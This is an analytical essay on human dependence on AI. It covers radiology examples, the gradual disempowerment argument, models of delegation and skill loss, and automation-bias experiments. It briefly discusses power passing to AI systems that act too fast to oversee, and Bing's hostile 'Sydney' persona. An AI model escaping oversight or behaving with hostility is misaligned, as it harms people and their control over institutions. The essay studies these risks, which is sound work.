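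Spare radiologists help only if somebody realises that they should step in. A doctor who asks another hospital for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer from the same software. Buying from different suppliers might not help either if they trained their programs on similar data. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that safeguards can look separate and still fail together, so what they rely on matters more than how many there are. But sharing software has a large advantage, because a supplier who finds a fault can correct it everywhere at once.

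People can also lose bargaining power to a system that works perfectly. Before the hospital bought its AI, the radiologists read 60 scans a day, and a strike would have stopped all of them. Suppose the software can now safely read 70 of the 100 daily scans by itself. A strike would then stop only 30, so the hospital needs the radiologists less, while they need their wages as much as ever. Patients may be glad that strikes do less damage, and it isn't obvious that society is worse off when one profession loses leverage, but the question becomes more serious if almost everyone loses it at the same time.

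### Systems too enmeshed to remove

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in an institution that removing it would fatally damage the whole. He admitted that this was nearly a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing in computers "may constitute an irreversible commitment". Kevin Kelly reproduces the passage in The Technium's *The Machine That Made Us*.

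His more interesting claim concerned how this comes about. American society after the Second World War could have survived without computers, according to Weizenbaum, but it adopted them so eagerly that they became essential to the form of society they had helped to shape. The fully staffed hospital shows how this can happen without anyone losing a skill or a job. It falls short by 40 scans a day in an outage because it has grown from 60 scans a day to 100 around the software. Its radiologists can do everything they used to do, but that is no longer enough. (It still reads as many scans during the outage as it did before it bought the software, so patients are worse off than in the past only if they or their doctors have given up some other option in the meantime.)

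Weizenbaum also thought that computers had preserved institutions that might otherwise have had to change. *computer power conserves power* (2021) quotes his reply to the common remark that the computer arrived just in time. He wrote that it arrived in time to save social and political structures that people might otherwise have renovated or allowed to totter. For example, a benefits office that can't keep up with its queue might simplify its rules. If it buys AI that can handle the queue, it can keep the rules and add more, until no human team could apply them. Weizenbaum thought organisations could have avoided computers when they first analysed their business systems and decided whether to adopt them.

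Enmeshment also gives people less reason to assume they can always switch an AI system off. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to do so, yet find it increasingly hard to act because it has no workable alternative.

The hospital example shows how this might happen. Suppose 1 scan in 100 shows a cancer, and a software fault makes the hospital miss half of the cancers, or 0.5 a day. If the hospital switches the software off with all its staff in place, 40 scans a day go unread, containing 0.4 cancers on average. If it has cut posts, 65 go unread, containing 0.65 cancers. Assuming an unread cancer is as bad as a missed one, and radiologists catch every cancer in the scans they read, the hospital should switch the software off if it is fully staffed and leave it running if it has cut posts. Its managers have the same right to switch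 the software off in both cases, but doing so after the cuts would make things worse.

This comparison slightly understates the case for switching off, because an unread scan stays in the queue, where someone can still read it, while a wrongly cleared one does not. But the hospital with fewer staff will tolerate a worse fault before it acts, and its managers may be slower to look for one. Sienicki and Sienicki don't regard this outcome as inevitable, and suggest independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over.

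### The gradual disempowerment argument

What happened to the radiologists in the imagined strike could in principle happen to people in general. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, without any AI system plotting against it or any sudden leap in capability. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
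2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively.
5. Because the systems depend on each other, trouble in one can make the others worse.
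6. If they drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may even be unable to secure basic necessities.

The argument depends mainly on its second and third premises, which apply Emerson's equation to the power people have over their institutions. People have this power to the extent that the institutions depend on them. AI gives an employer or a government an alternative to relying on people, which reduces that power.

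*The economy.* Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and that labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People have money to spend mostly because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work instead, households lose those wages, and firms have less reason to make what households want. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, good wages in the early years would be little evidence of what comes later.

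Competition pushes firms in this direction, as in the game between the two translation firms. The paper adds another pressure, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which students avoid an occupation they expect AI to take over and firms stop training people for it. The skills can then start to disappear before AI can do the job, and their absence becomes a further reason to adopt it.

Culture has always depended on people to spread its ideas and customs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited how harmful those ideas and customs could become, because communities that adopted ruinous practices tended to lose out to others. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on material without people, so an idea might spread without benefiting the people who hold it. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News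 stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small. This seems the least developed part of their case, because one odd persona is very far from a culture that no longer serves people.

*The state.* Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights, and that even a dictator needs police who will obey. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI firms paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing, a government could give less weight to what its citizens thought. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as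 oil revenue and can become less responsive to the people they govern.

One objection is that these systems check one another. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that relying on the state in this way would shift leverage from citizens to the state, because citizens would need it for their income while it would no longer need their taxes.

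### What kind of power people would lose

Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". *Domination* is being subject to illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions are just as useful when people lose power gradually.

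Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever while AI makes more and more of the economy's decisions. In Bales's terms, people would lose their say without being incapacitated. The harsher one, "absolute disempowerment", adds incapacitation, because AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. A person might reasonably accept the milder outcome in exchange for good health and a long retirement, but nobody would accept the harsher one, and evidence for one outcome is not necessarily evidence for the other.

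Bales's definition of disenfranchisement counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence over civilisation. If AI let the owners of a few companies run the world, humanity would therefore not be disenfranchised in his sense, although nearly everyone would have lost their say. Dependence on AI seems more likely to lead to rule by a few owners first, since people own and direct the systems that hospitals and ministries now buy. Kulveit and colleagues take this possibility seriously but argue that power could also pass to the AI systems themselves, because they would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely.

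Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. He was writing about takeover, but a gradual process that ended with AI systems running civilisation would also require AI that can do nearly everything people do for their institutions.

### Disputed premises

The argument assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need those people. Pensioners seem not to fit this, since in rich countries most of them do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them. They vote and own property, and they have working children who care what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners keep their votes and property because the rest of the population is still needed. This is hard to settle by observation because, as they say, nobody has seen a society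 that could do without human work.

Oil states are the closest test we have, and their outcomes differ. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remains one more than fifty years later. This suggests that institutions formed while a state needed its citizens can last long after that need has weakened. The test is only partial, because Norway still taxes its people and needs them to staff its schools and army.

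Institutions may also serve people too poorly today for the first premise to hold. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other political scientists have disputed their analysis, but if it is right, the American government often ignored people whose taxes and labour it needed, so being needed may protect people less than the argument supposes. People would then have less influence to lose, but they would also be less able to defend it.

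If the links between economy, culture and state operate regardless of human values, as Kulveit and colleagues say, they could spread improvements as easily as harm. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. But governments and public opinion eventually turned against smoking, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12%. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need a further claim to show that harm would win: companies, states and individuals all have their own reasons to hand more to AI. This may not be enough, since tobacco companies had strong incentives too and those were eventually overcome, though it took decades.

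Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to stop this process even if they notice it, because restraint is expensive and works poorly unless almost everyone joins in. If only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. They think intervention is still possible and propose, among other things, measuring AI's share of the economy and taxing AI revenues to pay for human participation. But they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

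AI systems that faithfully serve their users might help those users protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues list AI "delegates" that represent people's interests as one avenue for research, but insist that making individual systems obey their designers is not enough. Even with good advice, people may lack leverage. A citizen may understand perfectly well what her government is doing and have nothing that it needs. Owning some of the AI would give her leverage, and broad ownership looks like one of the better answers to the argument. Against this, the paper cites the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position. But many of those families stayed rich for generations, which is a much better outcome than being unable to afford food.

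Finally, the conclusion holds only if the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki, who treat gradual disempowerment as a real possibility, point out that delegation alone doesn't establish this. People who delegate may still have effective decision rights, other options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how each of these would disappear.

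### Electricity and literacy

Kelly replied to Weizenbaum in The Technium by taking the passage about computers becoming indispensable and replacing the word "computer" with "printing". The passage still made sense, and he thought "writing" or "the alphabet" would have worked equally well. Each of these technologies spread everywhere, reshaped society around it and became impossible to remove, and Kelly believes people are better off as a result. In his view, therefore, the fact that AI is indispensable and irreversible is not by itself a reason to worry.

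Weizenbaum's claim that removing a deeply embedded technology would do damage is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish that anyone will have reason to remove it. To find out whether AI is like literacy, we have to compare the specific ways in which dependence on each does harm.

Literacy does very well on that comparison. It can't fail overnight, because it exists in millions of separate heads, and no supplier can withdraw it. Readers of the same book may pick up the same mistake, but they can also read other books. And literacy generally made people more useful to employers and governments, which should have increased their bargaining power. (Printing was less safe in this respect, since a ruler could license or close the presses.)

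Electricity is a closer comparison, because it can be cut off and a blackout can kill people. Societies live with this dependence fairly safely because they have spent a century building in protection: several power stations feed one grid, regulators control what suppliers may charge, and hospitals have their own generators. Electricity is also easy to replace, since current from one power station is as good as current from another, and everyone notices at once when it stops. Its record supports the view that a society can make heavy dependence safe by spending money on protection, but gives no reason to expect safety without that spending.

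AI could have some of the same protections. A hospital could contract with two suppliers or keep a model on its own machines, and a regulator could require it to practise working without AI. Two differences would remain. An AI system can be wrong while appearing to work normally, so the people who depend on it may not know they need the backup. It can also replace the judgement that people use to manage their other tools. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a calculator does the arithmetic but a person still decides what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

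A hospital's backup generator needs fuel and regular testing, but it doesn't need to run every day to keep working. When a radiologist is the backup for an AI system, the hospital has to give her enough unaided work to keep her skill, even though the software could do that work more cheaply. How much practice she needs depends on how fast the skill fades and how quickly it returns.

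## A mathematical model of delegation and skill loss

A mathematical model can at least show which rates determine how much unaided work a radiologist needs. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) track two quantities over time: human capability *H*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and delegation *D*, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. In their model, delegating erodes skill, and people with less skill have more reason to delegate.

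### The two equations

The first equation gives the speed at which capability changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, and α sets its pace. The factor 1 − *D* is the share of work people still do themselves, so someone who delegates everything learns nothing. The factor 1 − *H* means experts have little left to learn. The factor *H* + ε means people learn by building on skill they already have. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again, slowly. The last term is forgetting, which grows with both skill and delegation, and β sets its pace.

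With the model's baseline rates (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), a radiologist at *H* = 0.8 who delegates a tenth of her work gains about 0.005 of capability per time step, while one who delegates nine tenths loses about 0.021.

The second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

*K* is the capability of the AI. The first term describes people delegating more when the AI is better than they are and taking work back when it is worse. The second term describes imitation, much as in Bass's equation, where people delegate more because others do. The constants γ and δ set the strength of the two motives.

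When *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable states, to which a group returns after a small disturbance: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. Which one a group reaches depends on where it starts. The full-skill state is quite fragile when AI is good. At *K* = 0.9, with γ and δ equal as in the baseline, even perfectly skilled people who delegate more than a tenth of their work will keep delegating more, because imitation outweighs their advantage over the AI.

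### The threshold

To look for a tipping point, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, with some random noise and with the AI unavailable in 5% of steps. They repeated this 50 times for each of 50 values of *K*. Average capability stayed above 0.8 while *K* was below 0.8, then fell steeply:

| AI capability *K* | Final human capability *H* |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
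| 0.95 | 0.045 |

They place the threshold near 0.85, though it ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they vary the other settings. The title refers to a result in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations, much as better AI destabilises human skill in this model.

The 0.85 threshold depends on how skilled people are when the AI arrives. In the equations, full skill stops being stable only at *K* = 1. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse below that value to random noise, which pushes some people into the dependent state. But the simulated people also started at *H* = 0.8, so any AI above 0.8 was better than most of them from the first step. When Park and colleagues instead started people at 0.95 with almost no delegation, capability stayed near 1 for every *K* below 1.

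### Failures and practice

The model predicts that occasional AI failures preserve skill, because people have to do the work themselves. At *K* = 0.9, final capability is 0.127 if the AI never fails and 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, if it fails a quarter of the time. The model leaves out the harm that failures cause. A hospital that lost its AI scan reader one day in four would have more skilled radiologists, but the outages would harm some patients. Scheduled practice without the AI has the same benefit without relying on unexpected failures.

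Park and colleagues also simulated required practice. At *K* = 0.9, capability is 0.159 with no required practice, 0.305 when people must do 20% of tasks unaided, and 0.528 when they must do 40%. The 20% policy preserves 92% more capability than no required practice, as they report, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Of the policies they tried, only the 40% one exceeds 0.5, the level they treat as the mark of resilience.

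The practice result also seems to depend on something outside the equations. If delegation stays fixed at *D*, learning and forgetting balance at roughly

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

With the baseline rates and 20% practice (*D* = 0.8), this is negative, so skill falls almost to zero. But the simulations also include a "scope" of 0.7, the share of tasks AI can do, which appears in neither equation. If scope caps delegation at 70%, then 20% practice lowers *D* to 0.56 and the balance is about 0.24, not far from the reported 0.305. People would then do 44% of all the work unaided, and most of the benefit would come from tasks the AI can't do anyway.

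### Where the forgetting rates come from

Park and colleagues took values of β from earlier studies, using the formula

loss = 1 − exp(−β × time)

Students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had not. A β of 0.047 per session reproduces this, since 1 − exp(−0.047 × 4) = 0.17. After 12 weeks with AI, endoscopists found 21% fewer tumours or precursors in relative terms, which matches a β of 0.02 per week, since 1 − exp(−0.02 × 12) = 0.21. β was fitted in the same way for satellite navigation (30% over 36 months) and airline pilots (38% over 240 months).

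Each of these fits one parameter to one data point, so the fit could not have failed. Park and colleagues concede that it has "zero degrees of freedom". They see value in one equation covering four fields, but any formula with a free rate of decline could be fitted to all four.

Some of the data points are also doubtful. The students' gap may reflect things they never learned rather than things they forgot. The navigation figure is derived from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. The pilots' figure depends on the assumption that if 38% of pilots fail a test, the average pilot has lost 38% of the skill.

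A follow-up study could at least test the predictions of the fitted rates. At a loss rate of 0.02 per week, endoscopists would lose about 65% of their ability to detect tumours in a year, which seems implausibly high.

None of these calculations tests the second equation, which produces the feedback between skill and delegation. The evidence for that equation is much less direct. For example, programmers accepted 30% of suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at first and 34% six months later.

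### School test scores

The main statistical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the share of people online as a proxy for *D*. They estimated α = 0.013 and β = 0.004, evidently per year, and the model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

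Internet adoption is a poor measure of delegation because a teenager with a phone may use it to cheat on homework, watch lessons or play games. Nearly all the data also predate modern chatbots, and schools changed in many other ways over those two decades. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation, but they note that scores fell before the pandemic and fell faster where more people were online.

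The 94.6% fit is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation is between countries that started at different levels. Park and colleagues prefer their model to simpler curves because it has only 3 adjustable numbers, against 16 or 30. Its BIC, a score that penalises each adjustable number (lower is better), is 521, against 547 and 541 for the other models. But their equation describes only how scores change, so it also needs a starting level for each of the 15 countries. The totals for the other models already include starting levels. Including them for Park and colleagues' model would raise its BIC by about 69, making it the worst of the three.

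Mathematics scores have recently fallen faster than the model allows. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the average fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025. With β = 0.004 and a score of 472, the model allows a fall of at most 1.9 points a year, or 5.7 in three years, even if students delegated everything and learned nothing. The 15-point drop between 2018 and 2022, a record according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), was also too fast. Either skill fades faster than the model predicts or something else is lowering the scores. Science scores held steady from 2022 to 2025 while reading fell by 14 points, which is hard to explain with a single measure of internet use.

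### Would the skill come back?

Park and colleagues call dependence practically irreversible, and write that after ten years of delegation, a society would need "centuries" of practice without AI to get its skills back. Their equation lets us check this. With the AI gone, *D* = 0 and there is no forgetting, so

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Starting from *H* = 0, the time needed to reach *H* = 0.5 is

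[ln(0.51/0.5) + ln(1/0.01)] / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

Everything then depends on α, for which the paper has three quite different values:

| α | Source | Time to regain half of full skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumed when fitting β to the four earlier studies | 4.6 sessions, weeks or months |
| 0.05 | Baseline for the simulations | 92 time steps |
| 0.013 | Fitted to school test scores | About 350 years |

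So the centuries come from the small α fitted to school scores, not from the form of the equation. In their supplement, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of about 2,000 steps for α = 0.05, which is about twenty times too long. Their figure matches 1/(αε), which doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns. Elsewhere they report 77.8 time units, which is much closer to what the equation gives.

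At the school rates, with β = 0.004, people who delegated everything for ten years would lose about 4% of their existing skill, and those starting from the average score could regain it in roughly eight years. Falling from the average score to *H* = 0.01 would take about a thousand years. The claim that a decade of delegation leads to centuries of recovery depends on people losing skill quickly and relearning it at the very slow school rate, and no single dataset in the paper supports both.

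The school rate also can't describe how a person learns. A child starts with almost no mathematics, and at α = 0.013 she would need 350 years of practice to become half competent. Children with teachers and textbooks take perhaps ten years, which would make α closer to 0.5. A society that had stopped practising a skill might have lost its teachers too, which could make recovery slow, but we can't estimate how slow from the PISA data.

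### Has AI already passed the threshold?

Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing an AI model's test score by a human expert's and capping the result at 1. They average this over four tests: general knowledge, programming, a medical licensing exam and a bar exam. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gets 0.57. GPT-4 passes the threshold in March 2023 with 0.86, and GPT-4.1 gets 0.96 in April 2025.

These are old tests made mostly of short questions, and GPT-4.1 already scores the maximum on two of them. A model can match a doctor on the licensing exam without being able to do a doctor's job. The conclusion about GPT-4 also depends on how its bar exam result is estimated, since a lower estimate reduces its *K* to 0.83.

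Even if *K* passed the threshold in 2023, the model doesn't predict when the collapse would happen, because its simulated time steps don't correspond to weeks or years. American workers still use generative AI only lightly on average, which may mean that the process is slow or that the model is wrong.

### Rival models of individual skill

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that people learn in proportion to how much they still have to learn, whether or not they have skill to build on. This assumption makes recovery much faster. Half of a lost skill returns after about 0.7/κ, where κ is the model's rate of both learning and forgetting. At κ = 0.3 a year, one of the paper's illustrative values, regaining half takes a little over two years.

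They are mainly interested in who decides how much to use AI. In one example, a tool helps novices and experts equally, and a worker produces 1 unit without it. With their illustrative rates and a tool of middling value, her best plan is to hand over an eighth of her work. Her output jumps by 11%, then declines as her skill fades. It drops below 1 after about seven years and settles 1.6% below what she produced without the tool. She may still have chosen well, because the losses are small and come long after the gains.

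The "augmentation trap" occurs when someone else decides how much a worker uses AI and she ends up worse off than she would be without it. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 of her potential under the manager's choice, compared with 0.86 under her own. Caosun and Aral also identify cases where AI leaves people better off in the long run, such as experienced doctors using diagnostic tools.

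*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents the closest rival to the enrichment paradox. Its model also has two stable states, but no single level of AI capability at which skill collapses. As AI improves, more people gradually end up in the low-skill state, beginning with those who have little skill or already delegate a lot. The two states appear only if people adjust their delegation to how well the AI performs. If delegation stays fixed, skill settles at one level.

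The three models therefore disagree about how much skill a fixed amount of practice preserves:

| Work done unaided | Park and colleagues, simulated at *K* = 0.9 | Caosun and Aral | Huang and Vishnoi, default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

All three agree that more practice preserves more skill, but this was predictable without a model. A hospital deciding how many scans its radiologists should read unaided needs to know how much skill a given amount of practice preserves, and that depends on rates that nobody has measured well. Huang and Vishnoi say that their model describes qualitative patterns and is not calibrated to human behaviour.

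*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that failures are good for people. In its model, workers put in less effort when they expect good help from AI, so little effort has gone into the work if the AI then fails. Making an unreliable AI more capable without making it more reliable can therefore lower average output. This result concerns output, so it is compatible with failures preserving workers' skill.

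Competition for staff could slow skill loss. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who can change jobs. They have a reason to leave an employer whose AI does most of the work, because they learn little there. Firms may then offer work without AI to attract staff. This should help most in professions with many employers.

### Shared knowledge

A society could lose shared knowledge as well as individual skill. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this loss in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, someone who works through a problem learns about her own case and adds a little to what everyone knows. AI advice about her case gives her less reason to make the effort, and she ignores the loss to others. If effort responds strongly enough to this weaker incentive and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each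 person chose sensibly. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to AI advice, which nobody has measured. It also disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates some knowledge by itself, and find that general knowledge then stops falling before it reaches zero. The level at which it stops matters a great deal, and would depend on how good AI becomes at research.

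### Learning from the tool

The equations for *H* and *D* leave out learning from AI. Yet *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. Park and colleagues can explain why calculators did little harm, since calculators do only a small share of our thinking, but not why they helped. When Huang and Vishnoi added a term for learning from the AI's output, the low-skill state remained, but at a higher level of skill. If such learning is as strong as forgetting, people who delegate everything end up half as skilled as the AI.

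Measuring skill with a single number may also miss what matters most in a human backup. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two learning histories leave people 68% accurate without AI but not equally good at catching its mistakes. A radiologist who delegates routine scans might get worse at reading them but better at spotting the software's errors, so she would be less useful during an outage and more useful when the software is working.

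### What would test the models

Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and accept that the evidence so far concerns their decay rates instead. To test the threshold, researchers could give similar groups AI systems of different quality for a long time and measure their unaided skill. A sudden drop in skill between two levels of quality would support the threshold, while a steady decline would count against it.

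Measuring recovery would distinguish the models even better. Suppose someone is down to a tenth of full skill and stops using AI. In Park and colleagues' model, she relearns slowly at first and about 2.6 times as fast once she is back to half of full skill. In Caosun and Aral's model, she relearns fastest at the start and has slowed by nearly half when she reaches half of full skill. The models differ much less for someone who has lost only a fifth of her skill, so short experiments with modest losses can't easily distinguish them.

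Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording over many months which tasks people delegate, and giving them unaided tasks at random. This would yield rates of learning, forgetting and delegation for the same people, which none of the fits above provides. Ordinary business records are not enough for a firm to tell whether it is still training newcomers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends the augmentation trap to whole organisations, argues that wage savings look the same either way, so the firm has to test its staff without AI.

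## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

The models of delegation assume that people compare the AI's ability with their own and act on the result. Researchers can test how well people do this by giving them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. Because they planted the errors, the researchers know which advice a careful person should reject. The best experiments also include people who work without advice, since people also make mistakes on their own. If 60% of doctors give a wrong diagnosis after software suggests it, and 50% would have given the same diagnosis anyway, the software misled only 10% of them.

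### A flight simulator in the 1990s

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment of this kind, *Does automation bias decision-making?* They had 80 students fly a simple simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges. Half of the students also had an automated monitor, which prompted them when the map or gauges called for a response. The researchers told these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

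The monitor failed to announce six of the session's 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the monitor missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without one missed 3% of them. Students with the monitor also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

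According to Skitka, these students underestimated the monitor, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently follow a system that they say they don't fully trust. Similarly, Aviation Today reported that almost all the airline pilots in a simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

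### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

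| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these figures to real clinics. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, which could have the opposite effect by giving the radiologists more reason to be suspicious.

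A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no unaided readings, so it could only compare readings made with wrong suggestions to those made with right ones. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually difficult, the radiologists would have misjudged some of them anyway.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, show how much this can matter. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis. So did 38.8% of the doctors who couldn't see it. About 70% of the apparent agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore have happened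 anyway, and the remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant. These errors were the assistant's own rather than planted, and an AI may well find the same cases misleading as doctors do. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations, and the assistant did improve the doctors' diagnoses overall.)

Two small studies of radiologists include unaided readings. In one that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The other, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, examined false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when AI marked a suspected aneurysm. Very experienced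 readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Experience seemed to protect readers more here than in the mammography experiment, but there were only 30 readings per group.

It isn't clear that people defer to AI advice because it comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. If that is typical, much of what researchers call automation bias is a general difficulty with judging advice. AI may differ from human advisers mainly in that it gives people much more advice.

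### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

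The physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference may combine the harm from bad advice with the absence of help from good advice.

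### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included a comparison without AI help and had far more participants (1,372 people in three experiments). The experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

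Participants could ask a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for help with each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short and confident explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, about 14 points fewer.

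These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If having it available made no difference by itself, then consulting it added about 46 points when it was right and subtracted about 27 when it was wrong.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three. Accounts of this research sometimes cite the first figure and sometimes the second. The pooled figure includes some people who earned money for right answers and found out immediately whether each answer was correct. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles where it would mislead them, so they gave its wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. Some would have chosen the same tempting answer by themselves, so the drop in accuracy measures harm better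 than how often people followed the chatbot.

*Confidence.* In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher, since the chatbot was wrong half the time. Both groups were overconfident, and the chatbot made this worse. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot gave them a right or wrong answer.

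The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle, and unaided accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. The rushed people consulted the chatbot slightly less often than the others (on 50% of puzzles rather than 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% and 75%). Under time pressure, frequent users solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

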